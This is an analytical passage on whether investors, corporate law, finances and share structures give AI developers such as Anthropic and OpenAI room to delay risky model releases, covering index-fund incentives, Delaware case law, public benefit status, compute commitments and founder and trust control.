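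Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, bases a similar argument on risk. Holding shares in many companies protects investors from the failure of any one of them, but not from events that hit the whole market. He therefore argues that funds should concentrate on those events and leave the running of individual companies to others. In his example, activist investors push a very large bank to take more risk for higher returns, and its managers resist. Gordon thinks index funds should back the managers, because the crisis of 2007–09 showed that the failure of one such bank can cause losses across an entire portfolio. Applied to an AI developer, the same argument gives investors their own reason to support restraint, so that restraint does not depend on managerial slack.

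Whether an investor gains from restraint depends on what else they own. In an invented example, an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion and all other companies together are worth $60 trillion. Restraint would cost the AI company 2% of its value, or $30 billion, but would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy half the value of the other companies, or $30 trillion. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company would break even if restraint cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1% of $30 trillion is $30 billion.

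| Investor | Share of the AI company | Share of the other companies | Cost of restraint to the investor | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-market fund | 1% | 1% | $300 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| Technology fund | 1% | 0.2% | $300 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| Investor in the AI company alone | 1% | None | $300 million | No cut is enough |

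The last row excludes the damage a catastrophe might do to the AI company itself. If the catastrophe would wipe the company out, the investor with no other holdings would break even at two percentage points, about twenty times the whole-market fund's break-even point.

Gordon's emphasis on risk suggests that the fund might accept a cut of less than 0.1 points, because investors will pay something to avoid a large loss. But the example omits AI's benefits to the other companies. If holding back a model delayed improvements worth 0.05% of their value, the fund would lose another $30 billion and would need a cut of 0.2 points. An investor who expects AI to enrich the whole economy may reasonably want it sooner.

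### Why index funds may not act

Kahan and Rock (2023) object that rivals' responses may cancel the benefit, leaving the fund with only the loss. In the example, if rivals undo nine-tenths of the reduction in risk, the restraint must cut the chance of catastrophe by a full percentage point before they respond for the fund to break even. A fund that also owns the rivals could ask them all to slow down, but it has no say over companies it does not own, including foreign and privately held ones. A common owner who tells competitors to hold back also starts to resemble a cartel organizer, and Hart and Zingales warn that managers who serve diversified owners might exploit their joint monopoly power.

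Kahan and Rock also object that corporate law focuses on the single firm, so a director who sacrifices one company for the good of a fund's portfolio conflicts with that law. In a reply also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) argues that law and practice have already moved beyond this single-firm focus. He concedes that present institutions and politics limit how deeply fund managers can get involved.

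Tallarita doubts that index funds will do much about climate change even if the law lets them, because many companies are private or have a dominant shareholder. Among the 253 coal, oil and gas companies he examined in a global share index, two-thirds of the market value was in companies where insiders owned more than 5% of the shares. This objection is probably stronger for AI. Holders of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, decide the outcome of its shareholder votes, and Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to its shareholders.

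He also argues that funds bear only part of the losses. They own large listed companies, mostly in rich countries, and do not bear the losses of small businesses or consumers. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but account for 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would do $300 trillion of harm, including lost lives and harm to people who own no shares. Restraint that cost $30 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points would be worth $150 billion to society. The whole-market owner would gain only $15 billion from it and would refuse to pay for it.

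Tallarita's point about time is weaker for AI than for climate. Most climate harm lies far in the future, and stock markets discount the future heavily. He calculates that a fund owning 1% of the world economy would spend $809 million in 2023 to secure $1 trillion of benefits in 2150 if it discounted at 2% a year, but only $2 million if it discounted at 7%. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it much sooner. A 7% rate reduces the present value of a loss five years away by 29%, and a 2% rate reduces it by 9%, so discounting would give investors who believed the danger was near little reason to ignore it.

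Fund managers' clients also have conflicting interests. One manager may run both a whole-market fund that gains from restraint and a technology fund that loses from it, like the two in the table, and it owes a duty to investors in both. Tallarita finds such conflicts among the funds that own Exxon and thinks they would discourage managers from pressing hard. He also worries that relying on index funds could weaken public support for regulation. His critics reply that if governments fail to act, some pressure from fund managers is better than none.

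### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholder proposals are the most direct evidence of what investors want, and so far they show little sign of demand for restraint. Boardroom Alpha, a research firm, counted eight proposals on AI in 2026, at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The one at IBM got 2.4% of the vote. Meta's shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals by wide margins, including one on how the company uses data for AI, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*.

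Microsoft's shareholders have shown more interest. In 2025, over 26% of votes supported a proposal for a report on whether customers, such as armed forces, misuse the company's AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by supporters of the proposal, gives that figure and says shareholders will vote again on December 8, 2026. The 2025 result is more than twice the average for social and environmental proposals in 2005. Microsoft has no founder with special voting rights, so the result probably reflects outside shareholders' views fairly well.

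Vote totals at founder-controlled companies can greatly understate support among outside investors. All ten shareholder proposals failed at Alphabet in June 2026. One asked for one vote per share and got 31%, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have had 96% without the Class B shares. These figures imply that the other holders cast about a third of the votes. If the Class B holders also opposed an AI proposal, 16% of the total would mean that about half of the outside votes had supported it. At the software company Palantir, a sponsor of a proposal for a human rights assessment said that 56% of investors other than insiders voted in favor.

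Some proposals never reach a vote. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* reports that four proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached its ballot, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had largely stopped ruling on such disputes. Submissions across the market fell from 951 to about 789, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 even if the regulator gives up its oversight (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

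Even a high vote would be weak evidence that investors will pay for restraint, because the Microsoft proposal asks for a report, which costs almost nothing. Proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026 also asked for reports, on how the companies would keep their climate commitments while AI uses more energy (Insurance Journal, 2026). An investor who wants to read about a risk may still object to losing 2% of her investment to reduce it. Asking shareholders whether they would accept a delay of a stated length and cost would be more informative, but they could not answer sensibly unless the company revealed a good deal about its unreleased models.

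### When alignment adds restraint

Aligning managers more closely with investors adds restraint when managers are more reckless than investors. A chief executive who rushes out a faulty model because she wants to be first may lose the company customers, and investors who could dismiss her would get more testing. Investors who hold shares across the whole market, or who care about people outside the company, could demand restraint that costs the company money. They would need enough votes to insist on it and enough information to know what to ask for.

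Alignment removes restraint when it ties managers to the share price of one company and the restraint lowers that price. Share-based pay does this even if every shareholder is an index fund. An executive with $5 billion of her company's shares would lose $100 million from the restraint in the example, and her shares would not gain value from other companies becoming safer. Her pay would give her the same incentive as the investor in the table's last row, although none of her company's shareholders was in that position. A takeover bid creates the same incentive, and so does a board seat for a venture fund with most of its money in AI.

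If her pay depended instead on the value of the whole market, she would still turn down restraint that cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, even though it would benefit society by five times its cost. That restraint would happen only if the law required it, enough shareholders voted for it out of concern for others, or a manager had the slack to choose it.

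## Where the slack comes from: law, money and information

A manager who delays a model at investors' expense needs the courts to allow it, which is usually the easiest part. She also needs enough money to pay the company's bills until the model goes on sale, and it helps if investors can't quite tell what she is doing.

### How a court would treat a delay

Most large American companies have Delaware charters, and so does Anthropic, so Delaware's version of the business judgment rule matters most. Suppose the directors of an ordinary Delaware company hold back a finished model for three months of extra testing, and a shareholder sues over the lost revenue. The case would go roughly like this:

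1. The company lost the money, so the shareholder has to sue on its behalf. She must first ask the board to bring the claim, or show that at least half the directors could not consider it impartially.
2. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the delay was good for the company. The shareholder has to allege specific facts that suggest otherwise.
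3. If she has none, the court asks only whether the delay could have had a rational business purpose. It does not ask whether the delay was wise.
4. Even if she shows that the directors were careless, she may collect nothing, because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Companies cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

A rational business purpose is easy to find. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois case, a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighborhood. The court dismissed the suit and supplied a business reason itself, that fewer people might come to games if the neighborhood declined. Directors of an AI company would find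 it easier to justify safety restraint, since a faulty model can lose customers.

Elhauge points out that people sometimes do a company a favor because they expect decent treatment later, which also makes a judge's task harder. Researchers, for example, might accept lower pay from a developer that promises to be careful. Breaking the promise after they join would raise profits, but they would not have accepted the lower pay if they had expected that. A judge enforcing profit maximization would have to work out whether an apparently unprofitable delay was the company's side of such a bargain.

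Directors do have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting with almost no documents to review. A board that delays a model should therefore look at the test results and discuss what the delay will cost.

Directors who study the same results and release the model anyway get the same protection. The main exception is for boards that don't monitor risks at all. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board probably needs some system for learning about dangerous models. Once that system is in place, shareholders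 will find it hard to sue over the risks the board chooses to take.

### Where the protection thins

Directors get into more legal trouble when they say that profit is not the company's goal. *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* discusses two cases in which courts put stockholders first. Strine wrote it while he headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, where shareholders bring most of these suits.

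Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends although his company had a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to cut car prices and build a large new plant, and he spoke of employing more people and spreading the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million and declared that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But it let Ford build the plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Ford would probably have done better if he had argued only that cheaper cars would sell.

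*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a website that carried most of its classified ads for free. eBay owned 28% of it and had started a competing site, so the two men who controlled craigslist adopted one measure to dilute eBay's stake and another to stop it from building a larger one. They said the second would preserve the site's community-minded culture after their deaths. The Delaware court struck down that measure, reasoning that directors of a for-profit company cannot use such a defense while disclaiming any interest in shareholder value. eBay did not challenge the free ads, and craigslist kept them.

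Both cases are weaker precedents against restraint than they first appear. In each, a large minority shareholder was competing with the company, or preparing to, and accused the people in control of singling it out. A delayed release, by contrast, costs all shareholders in proportion to their stakes. Elhauge also notes that no state has a statute making profit a corporation's only purpose, and that by 2005 thirty states had passed laws that allow or require managers to consider other groups' interests, though Delaware was not among them.

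Candor still carries some legal risk. In a 2006 decision about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court gave intentionally acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests as an example of bad faith. Directors can explain a delay in terms of customers' trust without fitting that description, but they come uncomfortably close to it if they announce that the delay will make the company permanently poorer for humanity's sake.

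Directors also cannot safely rely on their shareholders' other holdings to justify restraint. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should have considered how its business harmed diversified shareholders' other investments. The court held that the directors' duty concerned the value of Meta. An index fund therefore cannot sue directors for refusing restraint that would benefit its other holdings.

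The protection also shrinks when a company is for sale. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), once directors have decided to sell control of a company, they must seek the best price they can reasonably get. If two buyers made cash offers for an AI developer, its directors could not favor the lower bidder for testing its models more thoroughly. Directors can usually refuse to sell, though, so the rule affects restraint mainly when a company's independence is already ending.

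Conflicts of interest can remove the protection. If most of the directors had invested in a rival that gained from the delay, they might have to prove that the delay was fair to their own company. A sincere fear of catastrophe is not a financial conflict, but an executive who hired a testing firm she owned to study the model would have one, even if the tests were useful. Since March 2025, Delaware law has made such deals easier to protect. Approval by informed directors with no stake in the deal, or a vote of uninvolved shareholders, can now be enough.

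### What public benefit status adds

Since 2013 Delaware has also let companies become public benefit corporations, whose directors can be more open about considering interests other than stockholders'. They have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could emphasize "responsible" to justify delaying a model or "development" to justify hurrying one out.

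A director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and someone of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. This is close to the ordinary business judgment rule, but it allows a wider range of reasons. For example, the board could record in its minutes that a delay would cost investors $1 billion they would never recover, and that avoiding the harm was worth the money. A 2020 amendment gave directors more protection. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, and a director without a conflict who strikes the wrong balance has not acted in bad faith for the purposes of damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. The 2025 revision did not change the balancing duty.

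The public cannot enforce this duty. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that the status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that it would make it harder for shareholders to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit. Directors of ordinary companies seldom lose such suits anyway, so the status probably helps most when directors want to say openly that they are giving up profit for safety. It may also help in a sale, since the balancing duty presumably lets directors prefer a more careful buyer, but courts have hardly tested this.

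Shareholders who want to enforce the duty must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, at which 2% of Anthropic would have been worth $36 billion to $40 billion. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the requirement fell to $2 million, or about 26,000 to 29,000 shares at the company's estimated price of $70 to $78 a share. A rich individual can now sue over too much restraint or too little, though winning would still be difficult.

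Shareholders can end a company's public benefit status by a simple majority vote, unless the charter requires more. Strine thinks it is naive to expect a company to deny shareholders what they want when only they can vote. Special voting shares and trusts are meant to change who has the votes.

### Permission without money

A board may be free to delay a model but unable to afford the delay. In *Rents and Their Corporate Consequences* (2001), Roe argued that managers have more slack when their company earns more than it would under strong competition. A company in a fiercely competitive market earns just enough to cover its costs and the return investors require. If its managers spend money on something customers won't pay for, it will struggle to raise capital and may eventually close. A company that earns more can waste some of the extra profit and survive. In *Corporate Purpose and Corporate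 Competition* (2021), Roe applied the idea to demands that companies serve purposes beyond profit. Companies with market power can afford to meet some of those demands, but competition can make them unaffordable even when the law allows companies to meet them.

For example, suppose an AI company has $10 billion in yearly revenue and $9 billion in costs, including the return its investors require. Its managers could spend $500 million on a delay and still satisfy investors. If a rival's cheaper model forces the company to cut its prices by 10%, and it sells no more than before, the $1 billion surplus disappears. The business judgment rule would still protect the decision to delay, but the managers would now have to persuade someone to pay for it.

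By this measure Anthropic has little slack so far. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, so the underlying business was closer to breaking even or better. Anthropic's costs could also fall, because it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than long-term ones. Still, these results show no large surplus for managers to spend freely.

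Roe's argument needs some adjustment for AI developers, which can spend investors' money for years before they earn much profit. Shareholders who buy new shares can sell them to someone else, but they cannot demand their money back from the company. Cash already raised can therefore give managers slack even without much profit, at least until the company needs to raise more.

Anthropic appears to have roughly $200 billion, not counting fees or whatever it has spent or earned since the accounts in its October filing. Tully found $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in that filing. Mowshowitz, reading the same document, put the money on hand at $131 billion, perhaps because he counted other assets too. The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though a small part of that would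 have gone to existing shareholders who were selling.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $475 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) separates purchases of cloud computing from leases of chips. Later totals include more contracts, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the most recent total.

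| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment, 70% of it non-cancellable | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30, 2026 | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations as updated on November 10, 2026 | EconoTimes |

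Even the larger totals only approximate what the company must pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for contracts that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for contracts with no fixed price. So the bill could be as low as about $680 billion or as high as $1.07 trillion.

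For a short delay, the payment dates matter more than the total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, or about $17.4 billion every 90 days. That is slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. With $200 billion in hand, the company could pay at this rate for almost three years even if it sold nothing, leaving aside salaries and other costs. It could also keep selling its existing models while a new one was delayed, so it can afford to wait a few months.

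Staying behind for years would be much harder. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030. That averages about $117 billion a year after the first year, while annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion. Anthropic will have to grow or raise more money, and new investors can attach conditions that existing ones can't. Kahn reports that many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, only about $10.8 billion of the company's future revenue was guaranteed by contract.

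Commitments like these reduce slack much as debt does. In 1986 Michael Jensen argued that debt disciplines managers because they must pay out cash they might otherwise spend on projects of their own. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. An executive there may therefore have less freedom than the cash balance suggests, although nobody designed the contracts to stop her from being careful.

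The same contracts make some restraint cheaper. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it postponed a training run, it could use the chips it had already paid for to run safety tests or serve more customers. It would still lose progress on the next model, and that loss could be very large.

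The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If growth is higher, the extra revenue will give managers some slack, though they may prefer to spend it on more computing power.

### A budget for 90 days

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards fund restraint in advance. Before approving a launch, they should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue, the company's obligations to customers, and the effects on cash, financial forecasts and pay. Sharma wants boards to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis, and to keep enough money in reserve that it would not. He does not think every delay should last 90 days.

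He also wants companies to decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence would trigger one and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. A reserve is little use if an executive whose bonus depends on the launch can ignore the safety team.

Anthropic probably has enough cash to afford delaying a model. If the model would have added 10% to quarterly revenue, the delay would cost about $1.7 billion, less than 1% of the company's cash. Forecasts and executive pay are more likely to discourage a delay. A chief executive who has promised investors a March launch, and who receives shares if revenue reaches a target, has reasons to release the model however much cash the company has.

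A budget could help with this too. If directors have already agreed that a launch may slip by 90 days, a delay looks less like a failure and the chief executive is less likely to lose her job over it. In the earlier example, that risk made up $5 million of the $6 million personal cost of delaying. But investors who learn that the company has set aside $2 billion for delays may ask for the money to go into growth, so directors have to be willing to defend the reserve.

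### What investors cannot see

Investors don't know how dangerous an unreleased model is or what another month of testing would reveal, so they can't easily tell whether a firm delayed a release out of caution or because of an engineering problem.

Suppose investors are watching 100 AI executives, of whom 80 are competent and 20 are not. The competent ones delay 10% of their launches out of caution, and the others delay 40% because their engineering is poor. If each executive has one launch, investors will see 16 delays, eight from each group. An executive who delays is therefore as likely to be incompetent as careful, although only a fifth of the executives are incompetent.

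This uncertainty gives a careful executive some protection. If investors dismissed every executive who delayed a product, they would lose eight good managers along with eight bad ones. They may prefer to wait if replacing a chief executive is expensive. But the delay gives them reason to trust her less, and a second or third could lead them to dismiss her. The uncertainty also protects incompetent executives, who can claim to be careful too. If investors believed them, executives would routinely use safety as an excuse for late products.

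An executive could make her explanation more credible by giving something up. If she delays a launch even though it means losing her bonus, investors can be more confident that she means it, although a manager whose model doesn't work would have to take the same loss. Tying bonuses to launch dates would also discourage delays by executives who care about safety only a little, and they may be the majority.

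Shareholders can demand to inspect some company records, but the 2025 revision of Delaware law generally limits them to formal documents such as board minutes and the materials directors received. A shareholder might find out that the board discussed a delay without seeing the test results behind it. Directors have a milder form of the same problem because they depend on managers to tell them what the tests found.

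Investors' ignorance of safety decisions probably makes it easier for an executive to be reckless than to delay a release. Suppose a safety team asks for six weeks of testing and the chief executive allows two. The model comes out early, revenue rises and investors are pleased, unless something goes badly wrong. If she had allowed all six weeks, investors would have seen only a late launch. Spending on safety research is easier to hide than a delay, since a company can report billions of dollars of research computing without revealing how much went to safety. An executive who is worried about safety but wants to avoid an argument with investors may therefore choose a larger safety research budget even when a delay would do more good.

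Outside evaluators could narrow the information gap between managers and investors by checking whether a model is dangerous before its release. An incompetent manager could no longer blame safety for an ordinary engineering failure, and a careful one would have evidence to show her board. But evaluators cannot make a delay profitable, and investors who believed their report might still object to paying to protect other people.

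## Founder votes, trusts and foundations at AI firms

Shareholders who object to paying for restraint can usually vote in new directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive, but at several AI companies they can't. Founders of Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX hold special shares that outvote everyone else on most questions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let a body that investors do not appoint choose most or all of the board. Executives at these companies have slack even if shareholders are united and well informed, because shareholders have little power under the company's charter.

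A controlling holder is a person or group with enough votes to decide shareholder elections, regardless of their share of the profits. A mission guardian is a person or body that investors do not appoint and that may override them to serve the company's stated mission. Anthropic has both a controlling holder and a mission guardian.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

In its October filing, Anthropic set out five classes of share, of which only two carry a claim on profits.

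| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
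| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose seven members are the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the president and board chair; and five other co-founders. Any four of them can direct the share's vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Outsiders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are divided. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%, and each founder can also vote about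 240 million ordinary Class A shares.

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, lists the ways a founder can lose a place in the LLC: quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The limit on selling is loose, since by Lichtenberg's account a founder could give away 98% of her shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80%.

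The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's mission guardian. It has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the share sale. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and the other trustees are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company.

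*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of an appointment. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so a founder has the chance to object before a new trustee arrives, though the notice requirement does not give the committee a veto. Nasdaq rules normally call for independent directors to do the committee's job, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies with a controlling holder.

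The trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can, however, choose directors who would order a delay and remove those who wouldn't. Sharma describes one case where they have a more direct say. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. A company in a race will be tempted to make that claim, so this could become an important power. However, it comes from a company policy,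 which is presumably easier to change than the charter.

The trust's majority on the board has also been less solid than its four seats out of seven suggest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company before the share sale, reports that one of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026. Only the trust could fill the seat, and in early October the trustees still had not done so. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust lacked a working majority for more than four months.

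### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably do this with their Class E shares, which have few other uses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a rival loses those shares. Rijo also found two agreements in which charities permanently hand their votes to Dario Amodei. If other charities sign similar agreements, the founders could give away much of their wealth but keep the votes attached to it.

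An outside shareholder who thinks the trust is neglecting its job will struggle to get a court to intervene. Sharma reports that, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a full year and keep holding it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If Class A shares make up about 60% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, 10% of them would cost $90 billion. A shareholder needs only $2 million in shares to sue over the board's duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

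Amazon and Google are rich enough, and Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. But they hold Class N shares, which have no general vote and so probably do not count toward the threshold. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can each enforce the trust agreement without meeting the threshold. In practice, this leaves enforcement to the trustees and to the company and founders they are supposed to oversee.

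The final prospectus, issued in November, kept the main terms. Zinner found the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats unchanged, along with an extra approval requirement for one of those four. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each, and seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, well above the $81.3 billion in early reports of the public offering. It therefore has more money to spend, and hardly any of the new shareholders can tell it how to spend that money.

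Investors also lost the right to elect one of the seven directors. Holders of preferred shares had that right before the sale, and the founders' Class F share now carries it. Investors would regain some influence if the founders left, because the Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, but the board would be split into three groups with three-year terms, so they could not replace all three in one year if the seats fell in different groups. As long as the trust survived, even someone who bought every Class A share could not directly choose the other four.

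### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the shares, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

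The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have fought the restructuring in court. They agreed not to after OpenAI accepted a number of conditions, several of which bear directly on restraint:

- When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the company's mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
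- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

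OpenAI's rule on safety decisions goes further than ordinary benefit corporation law. Anthropic's directors may decide that avoiding some harm is worth a $1 billion delay, but they have to consider the $1 billion, whereas OpenAI's directors have to ignore it. On paper, OpenAI's rule protects restraint that sacrifices profit about as completely as any company's rules could.

The rule against weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions covers only what OpenAI treats as a safety matter. Signing a contract for chips or promising customers a spring launch looks like ordinary business, so directors may consider profit when they approve it. Those decisions may have made a delay very difficult by the time a safety question comes up. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, also leaves room for disagreement. A director who thinks faster progress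 will save lives could vote for an early release without considering shareholders at all.

The foundation has a financial interest too. With 26% of the company, it would bear $260 million of a $1 billion loss, money it could otherwise give to medical research or other good causes. Anthropic's trustees have no such incentive to avoid losses. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company, so mostly the same people ran the business and were responsible for protecting the mission from it.

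OpenAI's arrangement has better outside enforcement, since two state governments can go to court over a broken commitment without owning any shares. But those governments can also agree to change the commitments. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation when it tried to go public, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

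### Votes and profits in different hands

Meta and Alphabet rely on founders alone. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold roughly half the votes at Alphabet, with a much smaller share of the profits. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 with a class of high-vote shares that lets Elon Musk keep control of the board. Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage in general votes, but they have to agree among themselves, and they fill only a minority of board seats.

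Gardiner Means worried about managers whom no owner was strong enough to supervise. A controlling shareholder is easily strong enough, and is often also the chief executive. The remaining conflict is between the people who hold the votes and the people entitled to most of the profits. Elhauge's advice to direct moral pressure at the controlling shareholder still applies, but that person may now own very little of the company.

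How much a controlling founder would sacrifice for safety depends partly on how much she owns. In the earlier example, a $1 billion delay cost the manager $1 million through her own shares and pay and $5 million through the added risk of dismissal. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss avoids most of the second cost, but the first is usually larger for her. Lichtenberg's figures imply that each Anthropic co-founder owns about 1.3% of the company after the share sale.

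| Decision-maker | Share of the profits | Personal share of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hired manager in the earlier example | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Anthropic co-founder after giving away 80% | About 0.26% | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic co-founder today | About 1.3% | $13 million |
| Founder with 13% of the shares | 13% | $130 million |
| Sole owner | 100% | $1 billion |

So, counting the manager's fear of dismissal, a co-founder would lose more from the delay than the hired manager today, but less if she kept her pledge. This comparison shouldn't be taken too literally, because each co-founder's stake is worth about $20 billion at $83 a share, and someone that rich may barely notice losing $13 million. But she would lose $10 billion if a rival overtook the company and halved its share price. Her fortune probably has little effect on her willingness to accept a short delay, but it may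 make her much less willing to risk falling behind for good.

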